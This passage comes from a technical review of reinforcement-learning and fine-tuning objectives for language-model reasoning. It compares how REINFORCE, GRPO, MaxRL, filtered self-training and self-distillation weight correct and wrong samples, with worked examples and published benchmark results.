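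GRPO's entries assume a very large group. With 16 samples, the formula from Davis and Recht gives about 2.8, 1.9 and 3.3, because a group in which every sample fails provides no update. GRPO's idealised factor is the slope of 2 arcsin √p, which has no obvious meaning as a training goal. Davis and Recht say they are not sure why it would be a good choice.

A problem's influence depends on ∇p as well as the factor, and ∇p shrinks when p is near 0 or 1. In the two-answer model, the gradient of p with respect to the right answer's logit is p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the factor at a solve rate of 0.05 gives a push of about 0.05 under REINFORCE, 0.22 under GRPO, 0.53 under MaxRL and 0.95 under exact maximum likelihood. At a solve rate of 0.5, the push is 0.25 under REINFORCE and 0.5 under the other three. REINFORCE therefore pushes about five times harder on the problem the model already solves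 half the time, while MaxRL pushes about equally on both. This agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' comparison of gradient sizes for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition problems, in which MaxRL gave the largest gradients to problems with solve rates near zero.

With a baseline, part of the update comes from raising the probability of right trajectories and part from lowering the probability of wrong ones. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, write REINFORCE's gradient as the sum of these two parts. At a solve rate of p, the right samples contribute (1 − p) · ∇p on average and the wrong ones contribute p · ∇p. The right samples therefore supply 95% of the average update at a solve rate of 0.05, and 10% at 0.9. A later section covers whether lowering the probability of wrong trajectories helps in practice.

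Wen and colleagues use 1 − p in another way. They fine-tune on solutions from a much larger model and multiply each solution's loss by the fraction of failures among the smaller model's own attempts at the problem, usually two. Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.4% on a 500-problem mathematics test before training, 52.2% after training with equal weights, 57.4% with these weights and 59.4% with GRPO. This shows that a crude estimate of the solve rate can be enough to set useful weights, although the method isn't self-training.

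### Pooling right samples or averaging within each problem

When all the correct samples go into one dataset with equal weights, each problem supplies examples in proportion to its solve rate p. Each example contributes ∇ log p on average, so the problem's total contribution is proportional to p · ∇ log p = ∇p. The first update on a pooled dataset therefore has the same average direction as REINFORCE, because the factor of p from the number of examples exactly cancels the 1/p in ∇ log p that would have given hard problems extra weight.

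Averaging over the correct samples within each problem, then summing over problems, keeps that emphasis. Every problem with at least one correct sample gets the same total weight, whether it has one or fourteen. This is MaxRL without its baseline. Keeping one randomly chosen correct sample per problem has the same effect on average, but with more noise. Capping the number of correct samples per problem at ten, as ReST-EM does, lies between pooling and full averaging.

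Even with averaging, a problem provides no update when every sample in its group is wrong. Davis and Recht point out that a program can optimise log p exactly, where p is the solve rate, by sampling each problem until it has a fixed number of right answers. Getting one right answer takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 20 at a solve rate of 0.05 and 200 at 0.005, and the program would never stop sampling a problem the model cannot solve.

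These results apply to updates on fresh samples. A sufficiently flexible model that makes many passes over a fixed dataset can learn every solution in it, including the rare ones, and the shares then mainly affect the order in which it learns them.

The results on the number puzzles from the previous section are hard to attribute to these factors alone. GRPO led pooled filtering by 8.4 points after training on a set of easy puzzles and by 10.9 points after training on the 73 selected ones. When training used all 100 puzzles, Chaudhry found that 85% of GRPO's gain over the original model came from hard test puzzles. But GRPO's factor is only 1.4 times as large at a solve rate of 0.05 as at 0.9, so its fresh samples at every step and its negative weights probably mattered more.

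### Giving wrong samples partial weight

Wrong samples can also have partial weight. If correct samples have weight 1 and wrong samples have weight ½, the factor on fresh samples is the difference, 1 − ½ = ½. On average, a single update then has the same direction as with filtering and half the size.

The two methods give different results when the model trains on the same samples until it fits them completely. With weights of 1 and 0, the model learns only the right answers, and its solve rate on that problem jumps to 1. With weights of 1 and ½, a probability p of a right answer becomes p / (p + ½(1 − p)), which doubles the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that starts at 0.60, or odds of 1.5, reaches 0.75 after one round, 0.86 after two and 0.92 after three. On a problem where it starts at 0.05, it needs five rounds to pass 0.5. In general, if wrong samples have weight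 c, each round multiplies the odds by 1/c. Setting c = 1 is unweighted self-training, which changes nothing on average.

An unreliable answer check has the same effect. If it accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, filtering doubles the odds of a correct answer in each round. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives an example with two levers. The left lever wins half the time and the right lever always wins. If a player chooses at random and keeps only the winning pulls, the kept data contain twice as many pulls of the right lever as of the left. A model trained on these data wins with probability 5/6, up from the random player's 3/4, but it still pulls the left lever a third of the time.

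Qin and Springenberg also tested graded weights, which make better trajectories appear more often in the training data. In a simulated kitchen, a robot policy fine-tuned on a small filtered dataset scored 45.6, and sampling by quality raised this to 58.2. The size of the gain is uncertain because each method had three training runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 9 points.

### Does the choice of objective matter?

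Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling of the solve rate over the solve rate itself. On a single problem, every increasing function of the solve rate has its maximum in the same place. Across many problems, a model flexible enough to solve them all maximises each of these objectives by giving right answers a total probability of 1 on each one. They compare the choice to the one between logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard classifiers that penalise errors differently and perform similarly with enough data. They argue that the best rescaling will depend on the task.

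The MaxRL experiments found large differences, most clearly in image classification. A model that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 categories starts with a solve rate of about 0.001, and exact maximum likelihood is easy to compute because the model gives the probability of every category directly. Tajwar and colleagues found that REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with many samples per image, while MaxRL came close to exact maximum likelihood as the number of samples grew. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports that, on the same test, GRPO did better than REINFORCE but stayed further from exact maximum likelihood than a method with likelihood-style weights.

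Tajwar and colleagues then trained a small transformer (about 3 million parameters) to find paths through a million different mazes. A short period of ordinary training first gave it some successes to learn from. At every value of k they measured, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze had a higher pass@k than a REINFORCE variant with 128, and MaxRL with 16 samples beat GRPO with 128. When the models trained with the other two methods failed a maze on the first try, extra attempts at test time almost never helped.

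On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over the same data. GRPO and the REINFORCE variant reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, overtook them at about 30 passes and was still improving when training ended.

The largest test used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. Its pass@k exceeded both GRPO's and the original model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@k. This reduction depends on a perfect checker to pick out the right sample at test time, which is realistic for a formal proof but not for most questions.

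A replication by another group had less favourable results. In *SERA*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained the same 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K and tested it on a corrected version of the benchmark.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.8% | 53.9% | 84.4% |
| GRPO | 30.5% | 45.8% | 50.6% |
| MaxRL | 32.6% | 59.4% | 72.2% |
| PKPO | 19.9% | 70.3% | 90.2% |

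MaxRL again beat GRPO in every column, and its advantage grew with the number of samples. But it still solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the untrained model. The MaxRL paper reports that pass@k on this task stayed above the untrained model's for much of training. The results may differ because of the value of k or when pass@k was measured.

PKPO trains directly for pass@k, here with k = 16. The factor for pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, the slope of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. It is 7.4 at a solve rate of 0.05 and 0.0005 at 0.5, so a problem has almost no effect on training once the model solves it half the time. This would explain why PKPO has the best pass@256 and the worst pass@1 of the trained models.

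The trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k varies by method, however. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.7% on pass@1 and 69.3% on pass@256 over five benchmarks after GRPO training. PKPO gave 37.2% and 70.6%. The paper's own method, MaxPO, gave 39.9% and 74.3%, so relative to GRPO it gained more on pass@256 than PKPO did and lost less on pass@1.

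### How both positions can be right

Davis and Recht's argument about a shared maximum assumes that the model can solve every problem and that training continues until it does. The MaxRL experiments used models that couldn't solve every problem, and training stopped after a limited number of steps. Davis and Recht also say that the choice of function may affect the path training takes, and that its practical effect on many problems is hard to predict.

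Suppose a model with limited capacity can end training in one of two states, with different solve rates on an easy problem and a hard one.

| Measure | Solve rates 0.9 and 0.05 | Solve rates 0.7 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average solve rate | 0.475 | 0.450 |
| Average log solve rate | −1.55 | −0.98 |
| Average pass@16 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Raising the average solve rate leads to the left-hand state, which is better for someone who will use one answer per problem. Raising the average logarithm of the solve rate leads to the right-hand state, which is better for someone who can check sixteen.

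This trade-off doesn't explain why MaxRL sometimes improved pass@1 as well, but the speed of learning may. If training follows the average gradient in small steps, raising the solve rate on a two-answer problem from 0.05 to 0.5 takes 1.9 times as long as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 when the objective is the solve rate, but only 0.4 times as long when the objective is its logarithm. A higher learning rate wouldn't change these ratios, because it would speed up both parts equally. In a run of fixed length, using the logarithm can therefore let the model learn to solve more of the hard problems, and their solutions may then help with other problems. Consistent with this, Tajwar and colleagues found that training with MaxRL yielded at least one right sample for a larger share of the training problems than training with GRPO, and the gap persisted throughout training.

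On this evidence, the logarithm is a good default when the training set contains many hard problems and the model can make several attempts at test time. Its advantage should be smallest when most solve rates are high, because 1/p is then close to 1 for nearly every problem.

### Corrections for small groups

MaxRL optimises the exact logarithm only with unlimited samples. In the version with a baseline, the number of terms T is N − 1 instead of N, because the method makes no update when every sample fails. With 16 samples and a solve rate of 0.05, the factor is 10.7, about 54% of the exact value of 20. At a solve rate of 0.5, it is more than 99.9% of the exact value, so the shortfall is largest on the hard problems the method is meant to emphasise.

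Dividing each update by its expected shortfall would correct the average but would also magnify the noise, and it would do nothing for groups without a right sample. SERA instead moves samples from easy problems to hard ones. Chen and colleagues show that the shortfall is the same for every problem when the number of samples is

N(p) = 1 + c / (−log(1 − p)),

where c is a constant that makes the total match the budget. With 48 samples for three problems at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, the formula gives about 2, 4 and 42. Each problem then receives about 88% of its exact gradient.

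Under this allocation, a problem with 42 samples would count 21 times as much as one with 2 if the program averaged all samples together, so SERA scales down each sample's weight in proportion to the number of samples for that problem. Two samples of the easiest problem are also both right or both wrong 82% of the time, and then they provide no update. SERA therefore sets minimum and maximum group sizes and drops problems that are unlikely to give both a right and a wrong sample. It estimates solve rates from earlier passes over the data because it must choose group sizes before sampling.

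On the corrected GSM8K test, SERA raised MaxRL's pass@256 from 72.2% to 77.3% with the same number of training samples, while pass@1 rose from 32.6% to 33.0%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@512 rose by 6.7 points on the 2025 AIME, or two of its 30 problems, and by 7 points on a harder set. The image test supports the explanation more directly. The cosine similarity between the sampled and exact gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, averaged 0.63 with SERA and 0.43 with MaxRL. That comparison used exact solve rates, which aren't available for a language model.

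In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) asks whether the exact logarithm is the right target, and studies the factors 1/p^γ, where γ = 0 gives REINFORCE, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and higher values emphasise hard problems even more. For each γ, Zheng derives an unbiased estimate of a version of the objective adapted to the number of samples. Each estimate averages over the correct samples, then multiplies by a number that depends on how many are correct. If one sample in 16 is correct, the multiplier is 0.06 at γ = 0, 0.28 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1 and 8.5 at γ = 2.

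A large multiplier on a single success makes training noisy. At a solve rate of 0.05, about two thirds of the 16-sample groups that contain any right answer contain exactly one. MaxRL gives that trajectory a weight of 15, even if it was lucky, like the bakery solution that subtracted 12 from 20. Zheng shows that this noise grows with γ, fastest on the hardest problems, and that the best γ also depends on the test measure and on how easily each problem's solve rate changes. Maximum likelihood is therefore one reasonable setting among many. Zheng supports this with derivations and a stylised example, so it is still unclear how much tuning γ would help a language model.

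### Training on samples from an older model

All of these factors assume fresh samples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually takes many steps on samples from a model that no longer matches the one in training. Let π₀ be the model that produced the samples and π the model now in training. The current solve rate is still an average over the old samples if each one has the weight π(y)/π₀(y):

p = E₀[(π(y)/π₀(y)) · R(y)],

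where R is 1 for a right trajectory and 0 for a wrong one. This works as long as π₀ could have produced everything that π can. For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + log x, and the two are equal only when x = 1. Applying this to the ratio gives

p ≥ E₀[R(y) · log π(y)] + a constant.

Fine-tuning on filtered samples maximises the average on the right. Qin and Springenberg use this known result to explain that filtering works because it raises a lower bound on the solve rate. The bound is exact before training and loosens as the model changes. For a problem with a single right trajectory, a model that starts at a solve rate of 0.6 has a bound of 0.84 when its true solve rate has reached 0.9, while a model that starts at 0.05 has a bound of only 0.17 when its true solve rate has reached 0.5.

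A loose bound matters because further training can raise it without raising the solve rate. For example, a model that already gives only right answers can still raise the bound by matching the old model's mixture of right answers more closely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training on successes alone keeps a model near the distribution that produced them, which limits its progress until it samples again.

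Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each correct sample's loss by an importance weight, q(y)/π₀(y), where q is a slightly older copy of the model in training. As q approaches π, the bound approaches the true solve rate. In the lever example, once the model starts to pull the right lever more often, those pulls get more weight, so it pulls that lever more often still. With exact refitting, the odds double each time, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and the model ends up always pulling the right lever. Repeated rounds of filtering would make the same progress but would need new samples.

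The same compounding can amplify a chance imbalance in the data. If both levers were equally good and the kept data happened to contain 11 right pulls and 9 left ones, twenty refits would raise the odds of pulling right to about 55 to 1. The ratios for long trajectories can also become extreme, so Qin and Springenberg limit each token's contribution and shrink the total.

They used the method to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions written by another model. The model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a gain of three problems out of 30. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 64.1%, compared with 60.6%. They had no access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions and used those of Qwen before fine-tuning instead, so the weights were not true importance ratios. In robot-control tasks, the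 weights added little beyond sampling by quality. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes the method as a baseline and reports that it trained stably but performed worse than the paper's own method.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar correction for fine-tuning on fixed solutions. A fixed solution appears in the training data once per pass, however improbable it is under the model. Compared with sampling from the model, this is equivalent to weighting each solution by 1/π(y), the inverse of its probability, so improbable solutions get very large weights. Fresh samples don't have this problem, because improbable trajectories rarely appear among them. Wu and colleagues cancel the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way on 100,000 worked solutions from a public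 dataset, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 31.6%, compared with 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

This is consistent with MaxRL, which gives more influence to unlikely successes, because MaxRL's 1/p weight applies to a whole problem and doesn't change the model's relative preferences among its correct trajectories. The hidden weight pushes the model toward the wording of one particular text, even if the model already solves the problem another way.

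Multiplying by the model's own probability has the same weakness as importance weights, because text that is already likely under the model gains influence as training continues. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that this weighting helped in mathematics but hurt on medical questions. After training on 10,000 medical examples, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 29.2% with Wu and colleagues' method, below both its original 31.4% and the 33.4% from ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities raised the average to 42.0%. The same penalty added to ordinary fine-tuning gave only 31.0%, so the gain came from combining the penalty with the reweighting.

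## Weighting reasoning by its contribution to the answer

The weights in the previous section apply to whole trajectories. If the bakery solution that subtracts 12 from 20 passes the answer check, its meaningless subtraction gets the same weight as a correct step in a sound solution. Any digression in a sound solution also gets the same weight as its useful steps. Finer weights are meant to concentrate training on the reasoning that led to the answer. They need extra computation or information, and incorrect reasoning can still lead to a correct answer.

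### How much the answer check already does

Suppose 40% of a model's samples use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 60% use unsound reasoning and reach it 30% of the time. Samples with sound reasoning and right answers make up 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of the total, and those with unsound reasoning and right answers make up 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Keeping only the samples with right answers therefore raises the sound share from 40% to 0.36/0.54, or 67%. On a yes-or-no question, unsound reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time, so the sound share rises only to 0.36/0.66, or 55%.

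If sound reasoning reaches the correct answer with probability α and unsound reasoning does so with probability β, each round of filtering and complete refitting multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by α/β. If α and β stay the same, three rounds bring the share of sound reasoning to 95% in the first case and 80% on the yes-or-no question.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a related theorem for GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They assume that α is greater than β, that the group of samples is large, and that it contains both right and wrong answers. If s is the sound share and σ is the standard deviation of the grades, the average weight is

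(1 − s)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −s(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning.

In the example, these come to 0.72 and −0.48. On the yes-or-no question, they shrink to 0.51 and −0.34.

These are only averages. In the first case, an unsound trajectory that reaches the right answer still gets a weight of 0.92, the same as a sound one. A positive average for sound reasoning also doesn't quite guarantee that its share will rise. If the unsound successes all use the same shortcut while every sound solution is worded differently, the shortcut can gain probability faster.

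While training Qwen2.5-32B with a published reinforcement learning recipe, Wen and colleagues also tracked the share of right answers that had sound reasoning. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning several times. This share rose from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, Qwen answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions were still flawed. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

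They acknowledge that α may not exceed β when pre-training has left the model with a bias that happens to give the right answer, and that training then strengthens the bias. By the same algebra, training favours any feature that tends to accompany right answers, and they use this to explain why solutions often get longer during reinforcement learning.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) is less optimistic about answer-only rewards. Its experiments include asking a verifier model to predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. A training program can run a similar test using the probabilities of the model being trained.

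### How much the reasoning raises the answer's probability

Let z be the reasoning in a trajectory and a* the reference answer. *GeneralThinker* (2026) describes the calculation. The program cuts the trajectory just before its final answer, puts a* there instead, and runs the model over the result to read off the probability of each token of a*. The reward is

log π(a* | x, z) = Σ log π(a*ₜ | x, z, a*₁, …, a*ₜ₋₁).

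The reasoning's contribution is this quantity minus its value without z. Suppose a model gives "8" a probability of 0.10 right after the bakery problem, 0.95 after the sound reasoning, 0.30 after the unfinished reasoning and 0.90 after the lucky reasoning. In terms of plain probability, the three contributions are 0.85, 0.20 and 0.80. The unfinished solution now gets some credit for its two correct steps. But the lucky solution gets almost as much as the sound one, because "20 − 12" does make "8" more likely.

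Researchers have turned this probability into a reward in several ways. The simplest is to use π(a* | x, z) itself. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that this equals the average pass-or-fail reward over answers sampled after z, because it is the chance that such an answer matches a*. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), adds that if only one answer string counts as correct, the resulting updates are never noisier than pass-or-fail updates. The training objective is then the same, and the only gain is less noise. That gain should be small when the reasoning already states its result, because the probability is then close to 0 or 1.

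Plain probability also gives almost no signal on problems where a* is very unlikely, and the pass-or-fail reward has the same weakness. The logarithm avoids this, since a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.01 to 1. The average of log π(a* | x, z) is at most the logarithm of the solve rate, so increasing this average raises a lower bound on the maximum likelihood objective from the previous section.

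One unexpected synonym can make a long answer improbable, so *RLPR* (2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the average is 0.60, while the cube root of their product is only 0.20. *RLPR* then subtracts the score the answer gets without the reasoning and clips the difference. NOVER, which the survey also covers, ranks the trajectories in a group by the perplexity of the reference answer.

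The subtraction can help with yes-or-no questions. If unsound reasoning is inconclusive and leaves the right answer's probability at 0.5, the same as without the reasoning, its weight is zero and only sound reasoning counts. If unsound reasoning firmly concludes "yes" or "no" and is right half the time by luck, its weight is 0.5 when right and zero (after clipping) when wrong, and sound reasoning's share is 55% again. GRPO already subtracts the group's average, so only the clipping makes a difference there.

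*BrainCoT* (Gui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar weight to train a model that classifies brain recordings. It multiplies the loss on the reasoning by exp(−L/τ), where L is the loss on the answer and τ is a constant, so the model learns little from reasoning that doesn't yet help it answer. The reasoning texts come from templates filled with measured features of the signal, so the method isn't self-training.

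The extra computation is small because the program runs the model over only a few answer tokens, compared with the hundreds or thousands generated for the reasoning, and doesn't need a separate verifier.

### Valuing each step by sampling continuations

Another way to assign credit is to measure how each step changes the chance of success. Let V_j be the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from the end of step j. The program estimates V_j by sampling several continuations from that point and calculating the fraction that pass the answer check. The contribution of step j is V_j − V_{j−1}.

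Before the first step, the value V₀ is the solve rate p. After the last step, the value is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The contributions therefore add up to 1 − p or −p, which are the REINFORCE weights with a baseline. Weighting each step by its contribution keeps the same total but divides it among the steps.

Suppose the bakery problem has a solve rate of 0.6.

| Trajectory | Value as the steps proceed | Contributions |
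|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6 → 0.8 → 0.9 → 1 | +0.2, +0.1, +0.1 |
| Unfinished | 0.6 → 0.8 → 0.9 → 0 | +0.2, +0.1, −0.9 |
| Lucky | 0.6 → 0.5 → 1 | −0.1, +0.5 |

The unfinished solution gets credit for its correct steps and a penalty for stopping too early, which is impossible with a weight based only on the final answer. But the largest positive weight in the table goes to the faulty subtraction in the lucky solution, because that step leads directly to the right number.

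The estimates are also noisy. With 16 continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.125, so a contribution of 0.1 is hard to detect. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a common simplification that labels a step correct if any continuation from it succeeds. If a model recovers from a mistake 20% of the time, this rule will label the mistaken step correct with probability 0.83 when eight continuations are sampled.

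The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Chen and colleagues calculate that labelling ten trajectories of eight steps for each of 10,000 problems takes 800,000 continuations. *SAPO* reduces this by training a verifier, a copy of the model that scores each step. It samples continuations only from just before and just after the step where the score drops most, and corrects the labels if the error turns out to be elsewhere. This took a third to a half of the computation needed to sample from every step. The corrected verifier then ranks whole trajectories, and the model trains on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked ones.

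The table compares the accuracy of *SAPO* after three rounds with that of other methods on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. RPO also trains on pairs, but chooses them by the final answer.

| Model | Test | Filtering with fresh samples | RPO | GRPO | *SAPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 40.8% | 41.6% | 46.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 29.0% | 29.3% | 26.5% | 34.2% |
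| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 48.7% | 45.4% | 44.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | MBPP | 34.0% | 36.6% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MBPP | 28.3% | 28.5% | 25.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | 34.2% | 34.9% | 33.4% | 35.4% |

RPO is the closest comparison. *SAPO* beat it by more than 4 points on mathematics with two of the models, but by half a point or less everywhere else. On programming, choosing pairs by step scores made almost no difference. GRPO scored well above *SAPO* on mathematics with the smallest model, but below it in the other five rows.

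Li and Zhang (2026), in *K-STaR*, tested adding step scores to ordinary filtering. They trained a scoring model on the results of sampled continuations and used it to choose among solutions. On two sets of mathematics problems and two of commonsense questions, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9% to 67.5% with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and from 67.9% to 69.8% with ReST-EM. A Mistral model gained about 3.5 points with each method.

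### Comparing the model with a copy that has seen the solution

Continuations aren't the only way to find out which parts of a trajectory helped. A program can put a solution s in the model's prompt, run the model over a trajectory it wrote without that help, and see which tokens become more or less likely. The weight for token t is

A_t = log π(yₜ | x, s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

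Researchers call the model with the solution in its prompt the self-teacher, and the model without it the student. If the student gives "20 − 12" a probability of 0.4 and the self-teacher gives it 0.01, its weight is −3.7. If the probability of "36" rises from 0.5 under the student to 0.9 under the self-teacher, its weight is +0.6. The self-teacher doesn't write anything, whereas in rationalization the model writes new reasoning after seeing the answer.

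This weight is closely related to the answer's probability. Over a trajectory, the A_t sum to log π(y | x, s) − log π(y | x). By Bayes' rule, this equals log π(s | x, y) − log π(s | x), which is how much the reasoning y raises the log-probability of the solution s. The equality is exact only if the model gives y and s the same joint probability whichever comes first, which is at best approximately true. To the extent that it is true, the self-teacher divides the reasoning's total contribution among its tokens.

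Two methods from 2026 use this idea. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces SDPO, which takes s from the model's own successful attempts at the same problem and can also include error messages from the failed attempt. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Adding this feedback to the prompt changed the probabilities mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range. SDPO trains the student to match the self-teacher's probabilities for about 100 likely tokens at each position, rather than only weighting the sampled tokens.

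After at most five hours of training on the same hardware, SDPO averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Chemistry accounts for nearly all of this difference. On the other four subjects, the published scores for the two models average 67.4% with SDPO and 67.1% with GRPO.

On LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO needed a quarter as many samples to match GRPO's final score. Both methods were trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with half of the unit tests held out for the final evaluation. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the weights into a single number per trajectory, so token-level credit does not explain the whole gain. They attribute the remaining advantage to the richer feedback. After 60 training steps, a self-teacher that saw only the model's own solutions gave 42.6%, and one that also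 saw the error messages gave 48.3%.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces OPSD, which uses reference solutions from a dataset. OPSD samples one solution per problem from the student and stops it after 1,024 tokens, while GRPO samples eight, each up to about 16,000 tokens long. The table gives average scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | OPSD |
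|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.8% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 52.2% |

OPSD is about as accurate as GRPO, and its main advantage is that it uses less compute. With Qwen3-4B, it reached comparable accuracy while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. SDPO generates full solutions and adds a pass of the model over each one, so its savings come from learning faster. The added pass is much quicker than generating the text.

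The OPSD results warrant caution. A more powerful model wrote the reference solutions, so this isn't purely self-training. Zhao and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint out of up to 15. After the first release, they also found that the self-teacher's prompt used Qwen3's thinking format while the student's didn't, so part of the gain could come from imitating the thinking mode. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites a study in which a thinking-mode teacher that had not seen the solution accounted for much of the gain on direct answers.

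Both methods also need a fairly capable model. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with size across the Qwen3 models, but SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A weak model may not understand the solution well enough to judge its own attempt.

### When the self-teacher removes useful doubt

Hübotter and colleagues saw SDPO's shorter solutions as a benefit. On average they were less than a third as long as GRPO's, with fewer repeated calculations and fewer instances of "Wait" and "Hmm". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that removing these words can seriously degrade a model's reasoning.

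The researchers first measured how a model writes when it has seen the solution. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length, attempted 100 mathematics problems that it solved between 12.5% and 50% of the time. They counted how often it used ten words that express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words |
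|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer regenerated from the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with all its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The model wrote more briefly and confidently as the information in the prompt became more useful. That makes sense when the model can see the solution, because it has nothing to doubt, but the student has to work without the solution.

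Next, they fine-tuned the model on 800 correct solutions written with the full solution in view. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 20.2%, and accuracy on a 500-problem set fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. Training on 800 correct solutions written without help gave 51.0% and 90.9%. Every solution in both training sets was correct, so an answer check would have given them all the same weight.

SDPO had a similar effect. Training on about 14,000 mathematics problems with SDPO lowered the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The relative drop was 12.1% for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B. Leaving the reasoning section out of the solution made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. SDPO used a higher learning rate than GRPO in these runs, but lowering it only delayed the decline.

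For example, the SDPO-trained model got an AIME problem wrong. The task was to count the ways to fill a 2 × 3 grid with digits so that the rows and columns add up to given totals. The model correctly worked out that the top row must sum to 8 and each column to 9. It then multiplied the ten options for each column to get 1,000, without applying the condition on the top row. The GRPO-trained model kept checking its work and found the right answer, 45.

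The pressure against uncertainty words comes from the self-teacher's probabilities. Kim and colleagues found that the divergence between student and self-teacher at these words was 1.9 to 6.8 times the average across tokens. To test causation, they trained with GRPO and gave every uncertainty word a negative weight, even in correct solutions. Solutions became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This supports their explanation, but a comparison run that penalised equally common neutral words would strengthen the case. Asking the self-teacher to express more uncertainty helped only slightly.

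The same study offers a possible reason why SDPO does well in chemistry and badly in mathematics. The chemistry set has only six types of question, and the programming test used the same 131 problems as the training. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly scored well on them with much shorter solutions. With 512 problems, its training score fell behind GRPO's. SDPO made the model worse on new problems at every training-set size, especially the smallest. Brief, confident reasoning may be enough for familiar questions, while reasoning that expresses uncertainty may be more useful for unfamiliar ones.

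They also ran OPSD with its mixed prompt formats on Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy rose at first and then declined steadily, but with both prompts in thinking mode it fell from the beginning. Reporting the best checkpoint, as Zhao and colleagues did, would leave out a decline that came after an early rise.

Adhinarta and colleagues tested SDPO and OPSD on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and on OLMo-3-7B, and attribute most of the reported gains to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had. They also found that the self-teacher's updates align only weakly with the direction that would raise expected reward. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes relative drops of up to 17% on thinking models and concludes that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

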